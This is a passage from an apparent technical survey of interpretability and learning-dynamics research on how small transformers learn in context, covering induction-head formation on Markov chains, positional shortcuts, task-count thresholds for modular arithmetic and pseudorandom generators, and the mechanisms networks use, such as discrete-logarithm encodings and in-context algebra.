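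The networks learned the induction head every time, although a rough calculation suggests that they could get stuck at the starting point, where β and δ are both zero. If each average over the sequence is replaced by its long-run value, changing β or δ alone doesn't reduce the loss, and the first improvement is proportional to the product βδ. The loss is therefore flat at the starting point. It also falls equally whether both become positive or both become negative, so nothing in the calculation favours the induction head.

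The rough calculation leaves out two small biases, the first of which pushes δ upwards. Averaged over random ten-state chains and over states, the probability of being in the same state two steps later is 10.8%, rather than the 10% expected from the states' long-run shares. This is because some states are likely to repeat, and a chain that stays in the same state for two steps ends where it began. The state just before the current one is therefore a slightly better guess for the next state than a randomly chosen earlier one. Training therefore favours attention to the previous position in the first layer, even though the second layer isn't using the information yet.

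The second bias pushes β upwards. Suppose the current state is A and B often follows A. Wherever B occurs, the state before it was probably A, so A is slightly over-represented in the first layer's average at that position. The effect is only about 1/i at position i, since the average covers i states. Attending to positions where A is over-represented therefore shifts some attention towards the states that tend to follow A, which is a very weak version of what the finished induction head does.

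Near the plateau, for sequences of length N, these effects give

loss ≈ unigram loss − (I log N / 3N) β(1 + δ) − (F / 3N) δ

F measures the excess returns and is about 0.08 for ten-state chains. I measures how much the next state depends on the current one, and Gibson and colleagues proved that it can't be negative for any chain. The log N comes from adding up the 1/i effects over the whole sequence. They dropped another term from the β bias after finding numerically that it was negligible for these random chains.

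Both slopes are tiny when N is large, which is why the loss barely moves for so long. But attention depends exponentially on δ. In the reduced model, the hundredth position puts e^δ / (e^δ + 99) of its attention on the previous one, which is 1% at δ = 0, under 3% at δ = 1, 17% at δ = 3 and 60% at δ = 5. As the first layer's record becomes cleaner, matching becomes more useful, and this strengthens the training signal for a cleaner record. The loss surface is nearly flat at first and then falls steeply, so steady movement across it produces a sudden drop in loss.

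The same theory bears on the earlier question about the unigram stage. In two-state chains, F is the average of λ², so it doubles when the chains become symmetric, and I at least doubles. On this theory, symmetric chains would speed up learning even if the unigram solution did not delay it.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds a similar simplification in a task where a network matches items with labels. It proves that the weights keep a simple structure during training, and in its experiments the network learns only three effective parameters, which together form an induction head.

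### Formation time and the limits of the theory

In the reduced model, β grows faster than δ, at a steady rate proportional to log N / N. The time needed to form an induction head should therefore grow as N / log N if the network predicts only the state after the full sequence. Transformers are usually trained autoregressively, to predict the next state at every position. The shorter contexts then drive this growth more strongly, and the predicted time becomes about 2N / (log N)². Going from 256 to 1,024 states should make formation take about 3.2 times as long when only the final state is predicted and 2.6 times as long with autoregressive training.

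Gibson and colleagues tested the mechanism by removing one bias. After generating each sequence, they replaced its second-to-last state with a newly drawn one. This removed the excess returns between that state and the one the network had to predict, but left the longer-range statistics intact. The theory predicts that β will still grow in proportion to training time t, while δ will grow as t² because it now grows only through its connection with β. The reduced model behaved this way. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to the loss curve, because removing a specific cause changed the growth of δ as predicted without changing that of β.

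The N / log N rule also held in a less restricted network with learned embeddings, ordinary attention matrices and a feedforward output stage. The autoregressive version also showed the predicted trend. Both results required plain stochastic gradient descent, which changes weights in proportion to the gradient, and relative positional bias, which adds a learned number to each attention score depending on the distance between the two positions.

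Other common choices break the rule. AdamW, a training algorithm, rescales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients, so a small gradient needn't mean slow progress. With AdamW and autoregressive training, formation time was roughly constant across sequence lengths. Models with rotary positional encoding, which represents position by rotating the vectors that attention compares, did not follow the predicted scaling either. With large initial weights, δ grew quadratically whether or not the researchers removed the bias, and with small ones neither simple growth law held.

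These limits matter because the full transformer in the same paper uses both AdamW and rotary encoding. It has the same plateau and abrupt drop, so the general explanation may well apply to it, but the formula for formation time does not.

### Other n-gram solutions as near-stationary points

The theory of the two-parameter model covers one transition, from unigrams to bigrams. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) gives a more general reason to expect stages. An n-gram is a run of n states, and an n-gram predictor uses the last n − 1 states to predict the next. For data that requires n-grams, the paper proves that if a simplified transformer's weights implement a k-gram predictor, for any k less than n, they are close to a stationary point of the loss, where the gradient is zero.

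The bound on the gradient has two parts. One depends on the squared error of the k-gram probabilities estimated from the context and shrinks as the context gets longer. The other shrinks exponentially as the weights get larger. The gradient reaches zero only in the limit, hence "near-stationary".

A network near one of these solutions should therefore move slowly, even though a better solution exists. This fits the plateaus at unigrams and bigrams in the trigram experiment. The theorem doesn't imply that training must visit every simpler solution, and it doesn't determine how long a network will stay near one. That time depends on the small slopes that remain, such as the two biases in the reduced model. In both theories, the slope at the simpler solution gets smaller as sequences get longer.

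### Positional shortcuts

Training on unlimited new sequences doesn't guarantee that a transformer will learn an induction head. In a Markov chain, the useful earlier states occur at unpredictable positions, so the transformer has to find them by their content. If the positions are predictable, it may learn the positions instead.

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) studied this with a copying task in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*. Each sequence contains a special trigger token twice, and after the second trigger the network has to output the token that followed the first. In the training sequences, ℓ irrelevant tokens come before the first trigger, and another ℓ come between the answer token and the second trigger. The answer is therefore always at position ℓ + 2, and the second trigger is at position 2ℓ + 3.

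When ℓ = 3, for example, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is at position 5. A network can get every such sequence right by copying position 5 whenever the sequence ends at position 9. If the first trigger moves to position 2 and the length stays the same, the answer is at position 3, but the positional shortcut still copies position 5. An induction head finds the right token in both cases.

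Kawata and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer and proved that the variety of ℓ in training decides which solution wins. Their measure, the max-sum ratio, is

R = max(q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ / ℓ)

where q_ℓ is the proportion of training sequences with a given ℓ. R is 1 if all sequences have the same ℓ, and about 0.27 if ℓ is equally likely to be any whole number from 3 to 8. The positional shortcut needs a separate link for each length, such as from position 9 to position 5, and only sequences of that length strengthen it. Every sequence with a given trigger strengthens the same induction-head link, whatever its length. R compares the strongest positional link with the combined signal for the induction head.

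Multiple possible triggers divide the induction-head signal between them, so the threshold for R is inversely proportional to the number of triggers. The network handles unseen arrangements when R is below this threshold, but fails on some arrangements when R is above it. This result holds even with infinitely many training sequences, so the variety of layouts matters here rather than the amount of data.

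Adding more lengths can be an inefficient way to get below the threshold. If the lengths start at 1, the range may have to grow exponentially with the number of triggers. If they start at about the number of triggers, a range of similar size is enough, because short lengths count more in R. But longer sequences take more compute to process. For m triggers, the distribution that meets the condition R ≤ 1/m with the least compute per sequence uses lengths 1 to m, with probabilities proportional to length.

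The proof uses a simplified training procedure that takes one large gradient step for each of two weight matrices. The researchers also built the previous token into each position's input, so the network didn't have to learn the first half of the induction head. As a check, they trained an ordinary three-layer transformer with AdamW. As the variety of lengths increased, its accuracy on rearranged sequences again rose and it copied from the shortcut position less often, but the change was more gradual than in the one-layer model.

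In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that how often pairs of tokens repeat in the training data, and how reliably one token predicts the next, also strongly affect whether induction heads form in language models. Batch size and context length predict when the heads form, regardless of model size. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), leaving selected tokens out of the loss suppressed induction throughout training.

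## Task-count thresholds in modular arithmetic

In the Markov-chain experiments, every training sequence came from a new chain, so a network had no fixed set of tasks to memorize. Modular arithmetic tests more directly whether a network memorizes or generalizes, because the family of tasks can be small enough to count. Researchers can, for example, train a network on a third of the tasks and test it on the rest.

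### Equations modulo 29

Arithmetic modulo 29 uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 28. Each larger result becomes its remainder after division by 29, so 20 + 15 = 6 and 5 × 7 = 6. Because 29 is prime, every number except 0 has a multiplicative inverse. For example, multiplying by 10 undoes multiplying by 3 because 3 × 10 = 1. The usual way of solving simultaneous equations therefore still works.

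In modular arithmetic, though, a stored task that almost matches the right one is hardly better than a random one. Changing a coefficient from 3 to 4 modulo 29 shifts the answer by the value of the input it multiplies, which could be any number from 0 to 28. In linear regression, a slightly wrong weight gives only a slightly wrong answer.

In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on tasks of the form

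z = ax + by mod 29

where the coefficient pair (a, b) defines the task. There are 29² = 841 possible pairs. Each sequence contains 32 examples of one task, and each example has three tokens: x, y and z. With the pair (3, 5), the inputs x = 4 and y = 7 give 12 + 35 = 47, which wraps around to 18, so the example is 4, 7, 18. The inputs are random, so the network has to predict only z. It never receives a or b.

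Two examples are usually enough to work out the task. The first leaves 29 of the 841 coefficient pairs possible, and the second leaves one, unless its inputs are a multiple of the first example's.

The researchers separately varied the task count, K, and the fraction of the 841 possible inputs (x, y) that appear in training. Every task uses the same training inputs. A fraction of 0.6, for example, leaves 336 inputs for testing. The researchers then tested each trained network in four ways, on training tasks and on unseen tasks, each with training inputs and with unseen inputs.

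### Four phases

He and colleagues counted a network as successful on a test if its accuracy on the last example of the sequence reached 75%. The results fell into four phases:

| Phase | Training tasks, training inputs | Training tasks, unseen inputs | Unseen tasks, training inputs | Unseen tasks, unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution memorization | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
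| In-distribution generalization | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Out-of-distribution memorization | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Out-of-distribution generalization | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Random guessing gets 3.4% right, so a network with 70% accuracy has learned a lot but still counts as failing. The name "out-of-distribution memorization" is a little misleading, because a network can't have memorized the answers to a task it never saw. It must be using the context, but it can do so only with familiar inputs.

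Networks did better on unseen inputs when they trained on a larger fraction of the inputs, and better on unseen tasks when they trained on more tasks. Six-layer networks solved unseen tasks once the number of training tasks, K, reached 256, or 30% of the family. They also needed fewer examples in the context as K grew.

Accuracy on the training tasks fell at the same time. These errors must come from an imperfect calculation rather than too little context, because the last answer comes after 31 complete examples, when two would normally be enough. Accuracy also fell with sparse polynomials, but there the reason was that a general network needs more information from the context than one that has stored the training tasks.

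The phase diagram shows the best of three training runs, so it indicates what these networks can do rather than what they usually do. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, Qchohi and Rossi (2026) repeated the six-layer experiment with 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 tasks and reported medians over four runs. With training inputs, accuracy on unseen tasks was high at 256 and 512 tasks, whatever fraction of the inputs the networks had trained on. With unseen inputs, it was high only at the largest task counts, and only after Qchohi and Rossi had tuned that fraction. The threshold of 256 therefore looks well supported for unseen tasks with training inputs, but less so when the inputs are also unseen.

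Performance also depends on the training algorithm. When Qchohi and Rossi used IVON, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight, networks nearly matched ordinary training on the hardest test only with the largest fractions of training inputs. They also used these ranges to measure epistemic uncertainty, which is how much the predictions vary between plausible settings of the weights. This uncertainty dropped sharply at 256 and 512 tasks. Measuring it doesn't require the right answers, so it might reveal a threshold even without labelled test data.

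The number 256 also depends on the modulus. He and colleagues found that six-layer networks needed more training tasks when the modulus was 37 or 47, which give 1,369 and 2,209 coefficient pairs.

### Depth and the loss of the general solution

Transformers needed at least two layers to solve unseen tasks. As the number of training tasks grew, the two-layer network went from memorizing its tasks and inputs to solving unseen tasks, without first learning to handle unseen inputs on its training tasks. It needed 512 training tasks to solve unseen ones and failed with 256. Its accuracy on the training tasks also fell much further than that of deeper networks.

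When the six-layer network was trained on 256 tasks, its accuracy on unseen tasks rose and then fell by the end of the 200,000 steps. The four-layer network kept more of its ability to solve unseen tasks at the same task count, though some runs lost it too. Training on more tasks or more inputs prevented this decline.

The loss after a single example helps show which strategy a network is using. One example leaves 29 possible coefficient pairs, which give 29 different answers for almost any new input. A network that infers the task from context should therefore treat all answers as equally likely. If a network has instead stored 256 tasks, about nine of them will fit the example. When the true task is not among them, all nine answers are wrong, because only the true pair gives the right one. A network that relies on these stored tasks then assigns high probability to wrong answers, so its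 loss is higher than if it had treated all answers as equally likely.

He et al. saw this surge in the six-layer network with 256 tasks, and a milder one in the four-layer network. The four-layer network's loss then dropped sharply as it received more examples, which suggests that the network contained both strategies. With 512 tasks, no network of any depth had a surge.

### Does the network run out of room?

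The forum post *paper club he et al on modular arithmetic part i* compares the memorized solution to a switchboard, which connects each context to one of a set of known tasks. He and colleagues suggest that the switchboard fills up: beyond some number of tasks, the network can't store them all and has to work out the coefficients from the context. (The post also treats such thresholds as something that linear regression lacks, but Raventós and colleagues had already found one there.)

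This is a hypothesis. The comparison of depths supports it, since the smallest network skips a memorizing phase and the largest one returns to memorizing. But the six-layer network with 256 tasks is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of it, because that network found the general solution first and drifted towards memorization later. A lack of room can't have forced it to generalize if it eventually had enough room to memorize.

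By a rough count, the network also probably has enough space to memorize the tasks. The full table of answers for one task contains 841 numbers from 0 to 28, or about 4,100 bits. The tables for 256 tasks would take about a million bits, and a six-layer network of this size has about 19 million weights. A network that had learned to multiply and add could store just the pair of coefficients for each task, at ten bits per pair. The strong weight decay in these experiments makes storage harder, so the count doesn't rule out a shortage of space. Still, the limit may be how quickly a network can memorize rather than how much it can hold, and experiments on Markov chains have since compared these two explanations.

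### The training recipe

In early attempts to train these networks, the loss often got stuck, so He and colleagues made three changes.

First, they chose the training tasks in groups of four. Two values of a and two values of b give four pairs, such as (3, 5), (3, 11), (8, 5) and (8, 11), which form the corners of a rectangle on a 29-by-29 grid. They reasoned that a task should be easier to learn if the network already knows one of its coefficients from another task.

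Second, every batch contained equal numbers of sequences from each task, and all tasks used the same lists of inputs. With 256 tasks and 1,024 sequences per batch, each task appeared four times. Every network failed to train without this arrangement. When the researchers dropped both the groups and the balanced batches, the loss typically stalled at around 3.0, compared with 3.4 for giving every answer the same probability. Even with the full training setup, one four-layer network learned six of its 256 tasks almost immediately and the others much later.

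The third change was early stopping, which means keeping a copy of the network from before it loses the general solution. Choosing that copy requires testing the network on unseen tasks during training. The best results therefore depend partly on choosing the right copy and on picking the best of three runs.

### How new the unseen tasks are

With 256 training tasks in groups of four, nearly all of the 29 values of a and nearly all the values of b will appear in training, so an unseen task is almost always a new combination of familiar coefficients. Choosing 256 pairs at random would cover the values at least as well. But the rectangular rule ensures that each value of a in training appears with at least two values of b, and vice versa. This should make it easier for a network to learn the two parts of the sum separately.

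The tasks are also related to each other by simple arithmetic. For the four pairs above,

8x + 11y = (3x + 11y) + (8x + 5y) − (3x + 5y)

so the answers to three corners of a rectangle determine the answer to the fourth. If 256 training tasks were spread at random over the grid, a typical unseen task would be the missing corner of about 22 rectangles. With 128 tasks the figure is about 3, and with 64 it is less than one. A network that could combine stored tasks in this way would have much more to work with near the threshold, although it would still have to discover which combination fits the context.

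The result is still not trivial, because the network never receives the coefficients and can recombine them only if it has found some way to represent them. But the experiment tests recombination of coefficient values seen in training, much like the polynomial experiment in which unseen feature sets contained familiar monomials. A stricter test would keep some values of a and b out of training.

### Pseudorandom number generators

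Later work on pseudorandom numbers does include this stricter test. A linear congruential generator is a simple formula for producing numbers that look random:

xₜ₊₁ = (axₜ + c) mod m

A task is a pair of numbers, a multiplier a and an increment c. Each number in a sequence is the previous one multiplied by a, plus c, modulo m, and the network has to predict each number from the ones before it. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, a sequence that starts at 1 continues 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9 and goes through all 16 numbers before it repeats.

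In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer networks on sequences with fixed moduli up to 2^32, using 1,024 multipliers and 1,024 increments. With enough context, the networks perfectly predicted test sequences whose multipliers and increments were both absent from training.

Tao and Barkeshli (2025) then studied permuted congruential generators in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*. These generators use the same formula but output only a scrambled part of each number's binary digits. One of them is the default generator in NumPy, a widely used software library. With a modulus of 2^16, training on 512 values of one coefficient combined with 1,024 of the other was enough for low error on unseen pairs, and larger training sets helped little.

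| Tasks | Size of the family | Training tasks that were enough | Share of the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = ax + by mod 29, six layers | 841 | 256 | 30% |
| Permuted generator, m = 2^16 | about 5 × 10^8 | about 520,000 | 0.1% |
| Linear congruential generator, m = 2^32 | about 2 × 10^18 | about 1 million | 1 in 2 trillion |

The share of the task family used in training is a poor guide to how many tasks a network needs. The figures for the generators aren't thresholds either, because Tao and colleagues did not look for the smallest sufficient number of pairs at a fixed modulus. Tao and Barkeshli did vary the number of pairs, and as it grew, accuracy early in the training sequences fell while accuracy later in the test sequences rose. They read this as a shift from memorization to a more general strategy. But each pair contributed one sequence, so adding tasks also added data. With a fixed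 number of training steps, the network saw each sequence about 390 times in the smallest set and about 6 times in the largest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more tasks from that of less repetition.

The power-of-two modulus makes these tasks easier than they look. In the example above, odd and even numbers alternate, so the last binary digit repeats every two steps, the last two digits every four, the last three every eight, and so on. Tao and colleagues found that a one-layer network with m = 2048 copies the repeating digits from an earlier number and computes the rest. The distance back to that number is the largest power of two that fits in the context, and the network's accuracy jumps each time the context reaches another power of two. A new multiplier also shares its last few binary digits with many of the training multipliers, so unseen tasks partly resemble the training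 tasks.

Unseen moduli were harder, and networks needed at least three layers to handle them. The number of training moduli mattered far more than the number of multipliers or increments. Tao and colleagues recommend that the number of training moduli be at least a quarter of the test modulus. For a test modulus of 2,048, that means at least 512 moduli, or about 23% of those in the training range. The minimum is probably lower, since one of the networks they analysed had learned from only 128 moduli.

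The kind of sequence also mattered. Some sequences repeat within the context, so a network can predict them by copying. A network trained only on these never learned to handle unseen moduli, while one trained only on sequences with longer cycles did, without the usual delay of grokking. Training on many tasks may therefore help little if a shortcut solves most of them.

Networks trained directly on permuted generators with a modulus of 2^20 or more failed to learn them within 75,000 steps. Tao and Barkeshli overcame this by starting from a network trained on a smaller modulus and mixing in sequences from that modulus, which initially made up 1% of the data.

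Prime moduli don't have the repeating digits, which may be why they remain difficult. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used sequences in which each number is a weighted sum of the previous two, modulo 127. When networks had to infer the weights from context, a two-layer network could learn two such rules together, and deeper or wider networks learned three. None learned four, even though the tests used only rules from training with new starting numbers. When a tag before each number identified the rule, two layers were enough for ten rules and four layers for twenty, so most of the difficulty is in identifying the rule.

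The two-layer network failed to learn four rules jointly, but it learned them when Chen and colleagues added them one at a time. In the joint runs, they shuffled the sequences from all the rules together, without the balanced batches that He and colleagues found essential. The failure may therefore have more to do with the training method than with the number of tasks a transformer can handle.

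## How networks solve unseen modular arithmetic tasks

To find out how a network answers questions about unseen coefficient pairs, He and colleagues examined two-layer and four-layer networks trained on 512 pairs. They concluded that the networks use two algorithms, which they call ratio matching and modular regression. Both compute the answer from earlier examples.

### Reusing one example or combining several

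When an earlier example has the same ratio y/x as the query, ratio matching finds the answer by scaling the earlier example's answer. Suppose the task is (2, 3), so that z = 2x + 3y mod 7, and the context contains the input (1, 2) with the answer 1. The query (3, 6) also has a ratio of 2. It is three times (1, 2), and tripling both inputs triples the answer modulo 7, so the answer is 3 × 1 = 3.

The query (2, 5) has a ratio of 6, because 6 × 2 = 12, which is 5 modulo 7. The first example can't answer it alone. But if the context also contains (1, 0) with the answer 2, the two examples are enough together:

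6·(1, 2) + 3·(1, 0) = (9, 12) = (2, 5) mod 7

The same multipliers applied to the answers give 6·1 + 3·2 = 12, or 5 modulo 7. The rule gives 2·2 + 3·5 = 19, which is also 5 modulo 7. For this method, called modular regression, the network needs multipliers c₁ and c₂ that combine two earlier inputs to give the query. The answer is then c₁z₁ + c₂z₂. Any two examples work if neither input is a multiple of the other.

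A calculation that does not come from He and colleagues shows how much the difference matters. There are 30 possible ratios modulo 29, made up of 29 values of y/x and the case where x is zero, so each random example has about a 1 in 30 chance of matching a random query.

| Random examples in the context | Queries ratio matching can answer | Queries modular regression can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
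| 2 | 7% | 97% |
| 10 | 29% | almost 100% |
| 31 | 65% | almost 100% |

Ratio matching would need 89 examples to cover 95% of queries. The networks make their last prediction after 31 examples, when a network that used ratio matching and guessed the rest would get about 66% right, below the 75% that He et al. count as success.

Neither algorithm calculates the coefficients, but a network could solve for them first. In the example above, (1, 0) → 2 means a = 2, and (1, 2) → 1 then means b = 3. Putting those values into the rule gives the same answer as modular regression, so you can't tell from correct answers which method a network uses. The forum post *paper club he et al on modular arithmetic part i* interprets the general solution as a set of heuristics that improve as examples accumulate, rather than a process that first works out the task and then makes a prediction. Its author acknowledges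 that this interpretation is an inference.

### Encoding numbers by their logarithms

He and colleagues describe three skills the network needs: encoding numbers in a form that suits modular arithmetic, multiplying them to rescale examples, and adding the rescaled examples together. Ratio matching needs only the first two.

The encoding uses discrete logarithms. Modulo 7, the powers 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number except zero is a power of 3. A number's logarithm is its exponent, so 2 has logarithm 2 and 6 has logarithm 3. Multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms modulo 6. If the numbers sit on a clock face in order of their logarithms, multiplying by 3 moves every number one step around the clock.

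This also makes ratios easy to compare. The logarithms of (1, 2) are 0 and 2, and those of (3, 6) are 1 and 3. Rescaling by 3 adds 1 to both logarithms and leaves their difference unchanged. Two inputs without zeros have the same ratio exactly when this difference is the same.

For arithmetic modulo 29, He and colleagues used logarithms to base 27, because the powers of 27 run through all 28 nonzero numbers before repeating. They examined a first-layer attention head in the two-layer network that looks only at the current token and the two before it, which suits examples of three tokens. They kept the earlier examples fixed, fed in all 841 possible pairs (x, y) as the last input, and plotted the head's outputs along the two directions in which they varied most. The points formed small circles arranged around a large one. The logarithm of x determined a small circle's place on the large circle,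 and the logarithm of y determined a point's place on the small circle. Zero, which has no logarithm, was in the centre. The pattern stayed the same when the task or the number of examples changed, as a general encoding should, but it broke down in networks trained on too few tasks to generalize.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, found the same encoding in a simpler case, a one-layer network trained to multiply two visible numbers modulo 113. Earlier studies had found no compact pattern in such networks, which seemed to represent numbers with waves of every frequency. Nguyen reordered the numbers by their logarithms, and four frequencies then stood out. In this order, 496 of the 512 units in the feedforward block responded mainly to a single frequency, compared with none in the ordinary order. Many units also responded to the sum of the two logarithms, which determines the product.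 The same mechanism appeared in about 80% of training runs with different random seeds. Circles of logarithms therefore tend to arise when a network learns to multiply, and they don't by themselves show that it can learn a new task from context.

In the two-layer network, the numbers' initial representations, before any attention, split into two circles, one for even logarithms and one for odd. He and colleagues don't know why the network needs this split. Nguyen's network may have a version of it. One of its four frequencies is 56, half of 112, and a wave of that frequency only distinguishes even logarithms from odd ones. Adding such a wave to an ordinary circle would produce two parallel circles, but this doesn't explain the split's purpose.

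### Evidence for rescaling

The networks' answers are the clearest evidence for multiplication. He and colleagues gave the networks one example of the unseen task (6, 6) and then tested every query on a 29-by-29 grid. Both networks answered correctly on all 29 queries that are multiples of the example, counting (0, 0). These are the only queries whose answers a single example determines.

In the two-layer network, a second-layer head attends to the current example and earlier ones. Its outputs also form circles of logarithms, but these change with the task and the position in the sequence. He and colleagues infer that the head uses the context to rescale examples, which is plausible because rescaling has to depend on the earlier examples. However, the two plotted directions account for only about 20% of the variation in the head's outputs, compared with about 40% for the first-layer head.

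The researchers also measured how similar the layers' output vectors were for different inputs. The vectors were grouped by the ratio y/x, so (1, 2) and (3, 6) would be in the same group. Later attention could use these groups to find an example with the same ratio. This would resemble an induction head, except that it would match ratios instead of identical tokens and would have to rescale the answer before copying it. Activations in the feedforward blocks showed further signs of multiplication.

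The four-layer network was harder to interpret. Its initial number representations had no clear circles, but an attention head produced a circle of circles that went around twice before returning to its start. Two other heads together seemed to perform the same function as the two-layer network's second head.

### Why depth matters for combining examples

The two networks' grids differ once the context contains more than one example. Both networks answered many queries that were not multiples of any earlier example, but the four-layer network answered far more of them. Its internal similarity patterns also differed between contexts with two examples and contexts with many. He and colleagues conclude that deeper networks shift from ratio matching to modular regression as examples accumulate. The two-layer network still relied heavily on ratio matching and combined examples imperfectly.

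Part of this shift would happen in any competent network, because one example allows only ratio matching. Two examples are usually enough for exact modular regression, so a network that solved the equations exactly would have jumped to nearly full accuracy at two. In the six-layer networks that Qchohi and Rossi trained, accuracy instead rose steadily as the context grew from 1 to 32 examples.

The arithmetic suggests why this is hard. For two examples, the first multiplier is

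c₁ = (x·y₂ − y·x₂) / (x₁·y₂ − y₁·x₂)

In the example modulo 7, this is (0 − 5) / (0 − 2), or 5/2, which equals 6. The network has to do four multiplications, two subtractions and a division to find one multiplier, then find the other, then rescale the answers and add them, all without writing down intermediate results. Ratio matching needs one comparison and one rescaling. Two layers may allow too few steps for the longer calculation.

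A longer context makes an imperfect method more reliable. Thirty-one examples form 465 pairs, and nearly every pair determines the same answer. A network that can handle only some combinations is more likely to find one it can handle, and the correct answers from many combinations can outweigh a few errors.

He and colleagues tested this idea by putting wrong answers into the context. In long sequences, a single wrong answer did not affect the four-layer network, and it still performed well when about 40% of the answers were wrong. At that level, only about 36% of pairs, roughly 167, contain two correct examples. Those pairs all give the same answer, while the answers from the other 298 or so are spread over 29 possible values. Pooling would therefore still work at a level of corruption that would make a method based on one pair unreliable. He and colleagues suggest a weighted average of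 the examples. Averaging the numbers would make no sense in modular arithmetic, so the network would presumably have to average scores for the possible answers.

The two-layer network was much more sensitive to a single error. Pure ratio matching would be quite robust to one, since on average only one of the 31 examples matches the query and the rest are irrelevant. The network's sensitivity is therefore another sign that it combines examples, but does so badly.

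He and colleagues attribute the difference between the networks to the two-layer network's limited capacity. That could mean too few sequential steps or too few weights, and adding layers increases both. In the grid comparison, the four-layer network also trained on 80% of the possible inputs, compared with 60% for the two-layer network, and used larger batches. These training differences may partly explain the gap in the networks' ability to combine examples.

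### The case for skill composition

He and colleagues describe the general solution as a composition of skills, and their behavioural evidence supports part of this. On an unseen task, a network can't reliably answer a query with an unmatched ratio unless it uses information from at least two examples, and the four-layer network answers such queries well. But its answers alone don't show whether it rescales the examples and then adds them or solves for a and b.

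The evidence for the separate steps comes from the shapes of internal activations. It's reasonably good for encoding, where the pattern is clear, stable across tasks and missing from networks that fail to generalize. It's weaker for multiplication and weakest for addition, the skill that distinguishes modular regression from ratio matching. He and colleagues searched the feedforward blocks for the signals that earlier researchers had found in networks trained on modular addition, but found no clear ones. They also left the normalization layers and the heads without circles for later work, and say they don't understand every part of the deeper networks.

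A network can also solve a composite problem without visibly solving its parts. In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) trained eight-layer networks to infer the hidden numbers a and b in b^(a^x) mod 59. The natural method is to calculate a^x first, then raise b to that power. Some networks received examples of the two simple powers before the combined problem in the same sequence. Others trained on the same kinds of problem, but in separate sequences. Both groups did well on unseen combinations of a and b.

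To look for the intermediate results, the researchers trained a linear classifier to read a^x and b from the activations. It succeeded in the networks that had seen the parts first, especially in the middle layers, where an intermediate result should be, and did much worse in the other group. The researchers then gave the first group simple examples with one pair of hidden numbers, followed by a combined problem with another pair. Networks trained on sequences with short combined sections failed completely, which confirmed that they relied on the parts. Those trained with longer combined sections recovered slightly, so they had probably learned a mixture of strategies.

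A linear classifier can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form, so its failure doesn't prove that the second group skipped the intermediate step. The same approach would still be a good way to test modular regression. Researchers could try to read the multipliers c₁ and c₂ from the four-layer network's activations, change them there, and check whether the answer changes as the formula predicts.

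### Symbols whose meaning changes

The circles of logarithms depend on each token having a fixed meaning. A network can store the position of 5 on a circle because 5 is always the same number. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) removed this advantage by giving the symbols new meanings in every sequence.

Their problems come from groups. A group is a set with an associative rule, meaning (xy)z = x(yz), for combining any two elements into a third. One element, the identity, leaves the others unchanged, and every combination can be undone. Examples include addition modulo n and the rotations and reflections of a square, where the order of the two elements can matter. For each training sequence, the elements of one or more of 11 groups were randomly assigned to 16 symbols, and the sequence listed 200 facts such as "ab = c". There are 29 billion ways to assign symbols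 to a ten-element group, so a network is very unlikely to memorize the tasks.

A four-layer network reached nearly perfect accuracy, even on facts that it could not copy from the context. It did about as well on three eight-element groups that were absent from training as on the eight-element groups it had trained on. Todd and colleagues identified four main mechanisms:

- Copying repeats the answer when the same fact appeared earlier.
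- Commutative copying answers "ab" with the earlier answer to "ba".
- Identity recognition notices that one symbol in the query is the identity and answers with the other.
- Cancellation lists the symbols that belong to the same group and rules out those that can't be the answer.

Cancellation works by elimination, somewhat like sudoku, and doesn't require the network to identify what each symbol stands for. Suppose a group has three elements, k, m and t, and the context contains "mm = t" and "mk = m". Combining m with different elements must give different results, so "mt" can't be t or m and must be k.

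The evidence for these mechanisms is stronger than the evidence for modular regression, because Todd and colleagues changed the network's activations and observed the effects. Copying depended almost entirely on one attention head. When they transplanted that head's activations from a sequence with a copyable answer into a sequence without one, the probability of the copied answer rose by 0.91 on average. No other head had an effect above 0.08. The same head also performed commutative copying, even where the order matters and the copied answer is often wrong.

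For identity recognition, one part of the network promotes both symbols in the query and another suppresses the identity. When the researchers pushed the activations in the direction associated with identity facts, the network answered with a symbol from the query 99.2% of the time, even though neither was correct. When they also inserted a false fact that made the left-hand symbol look like the identity, the network chose the right-hand symbol 96.1% of the time.

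These mechanisms work on other algebraic structures only if those structures have the properties the mechanisms rely on. On quasigroups, which obey the cancellation rule but need not be associative, the network correctly answered at most half of the questions whose answers it could not copy. It correctly answered about 100% of the subset where cancellation leaves only one possible answer.

The networks were much worse at deriving a new fact by chaining several others through associativity. Accuracy on problems designed to require this was about 60% with 50 facts in the context and 40% with 200. This ability was also the last to improve during training. The pattern resembles the modular arithmetic results, where rescaling a single example was easier than combining several. Commutative copying looks like a simpler counterpart to ratio matching, since both adapt one earlier example to fit the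 query.

Cancellation has no obvious counterpart in He and colleagues' networks. Todd and colleagues conclude that a task's structure determines whether a network learns geometric representations, such as circles, or relations between symbols. Their comparison with earlier arithmetic experiments supports this, but their setting differs from He and colleagues' in more than whether symbols have fixed meanings. He and colleagues' networks have to infer the coefficients of a rule, while Todd and colleagues' have to infer an entire combination table. A better-controlled test would keep the equation z = ax + by and give the numbers new symbols in every sequence.

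## Four strategies for a limited set of Markov chains

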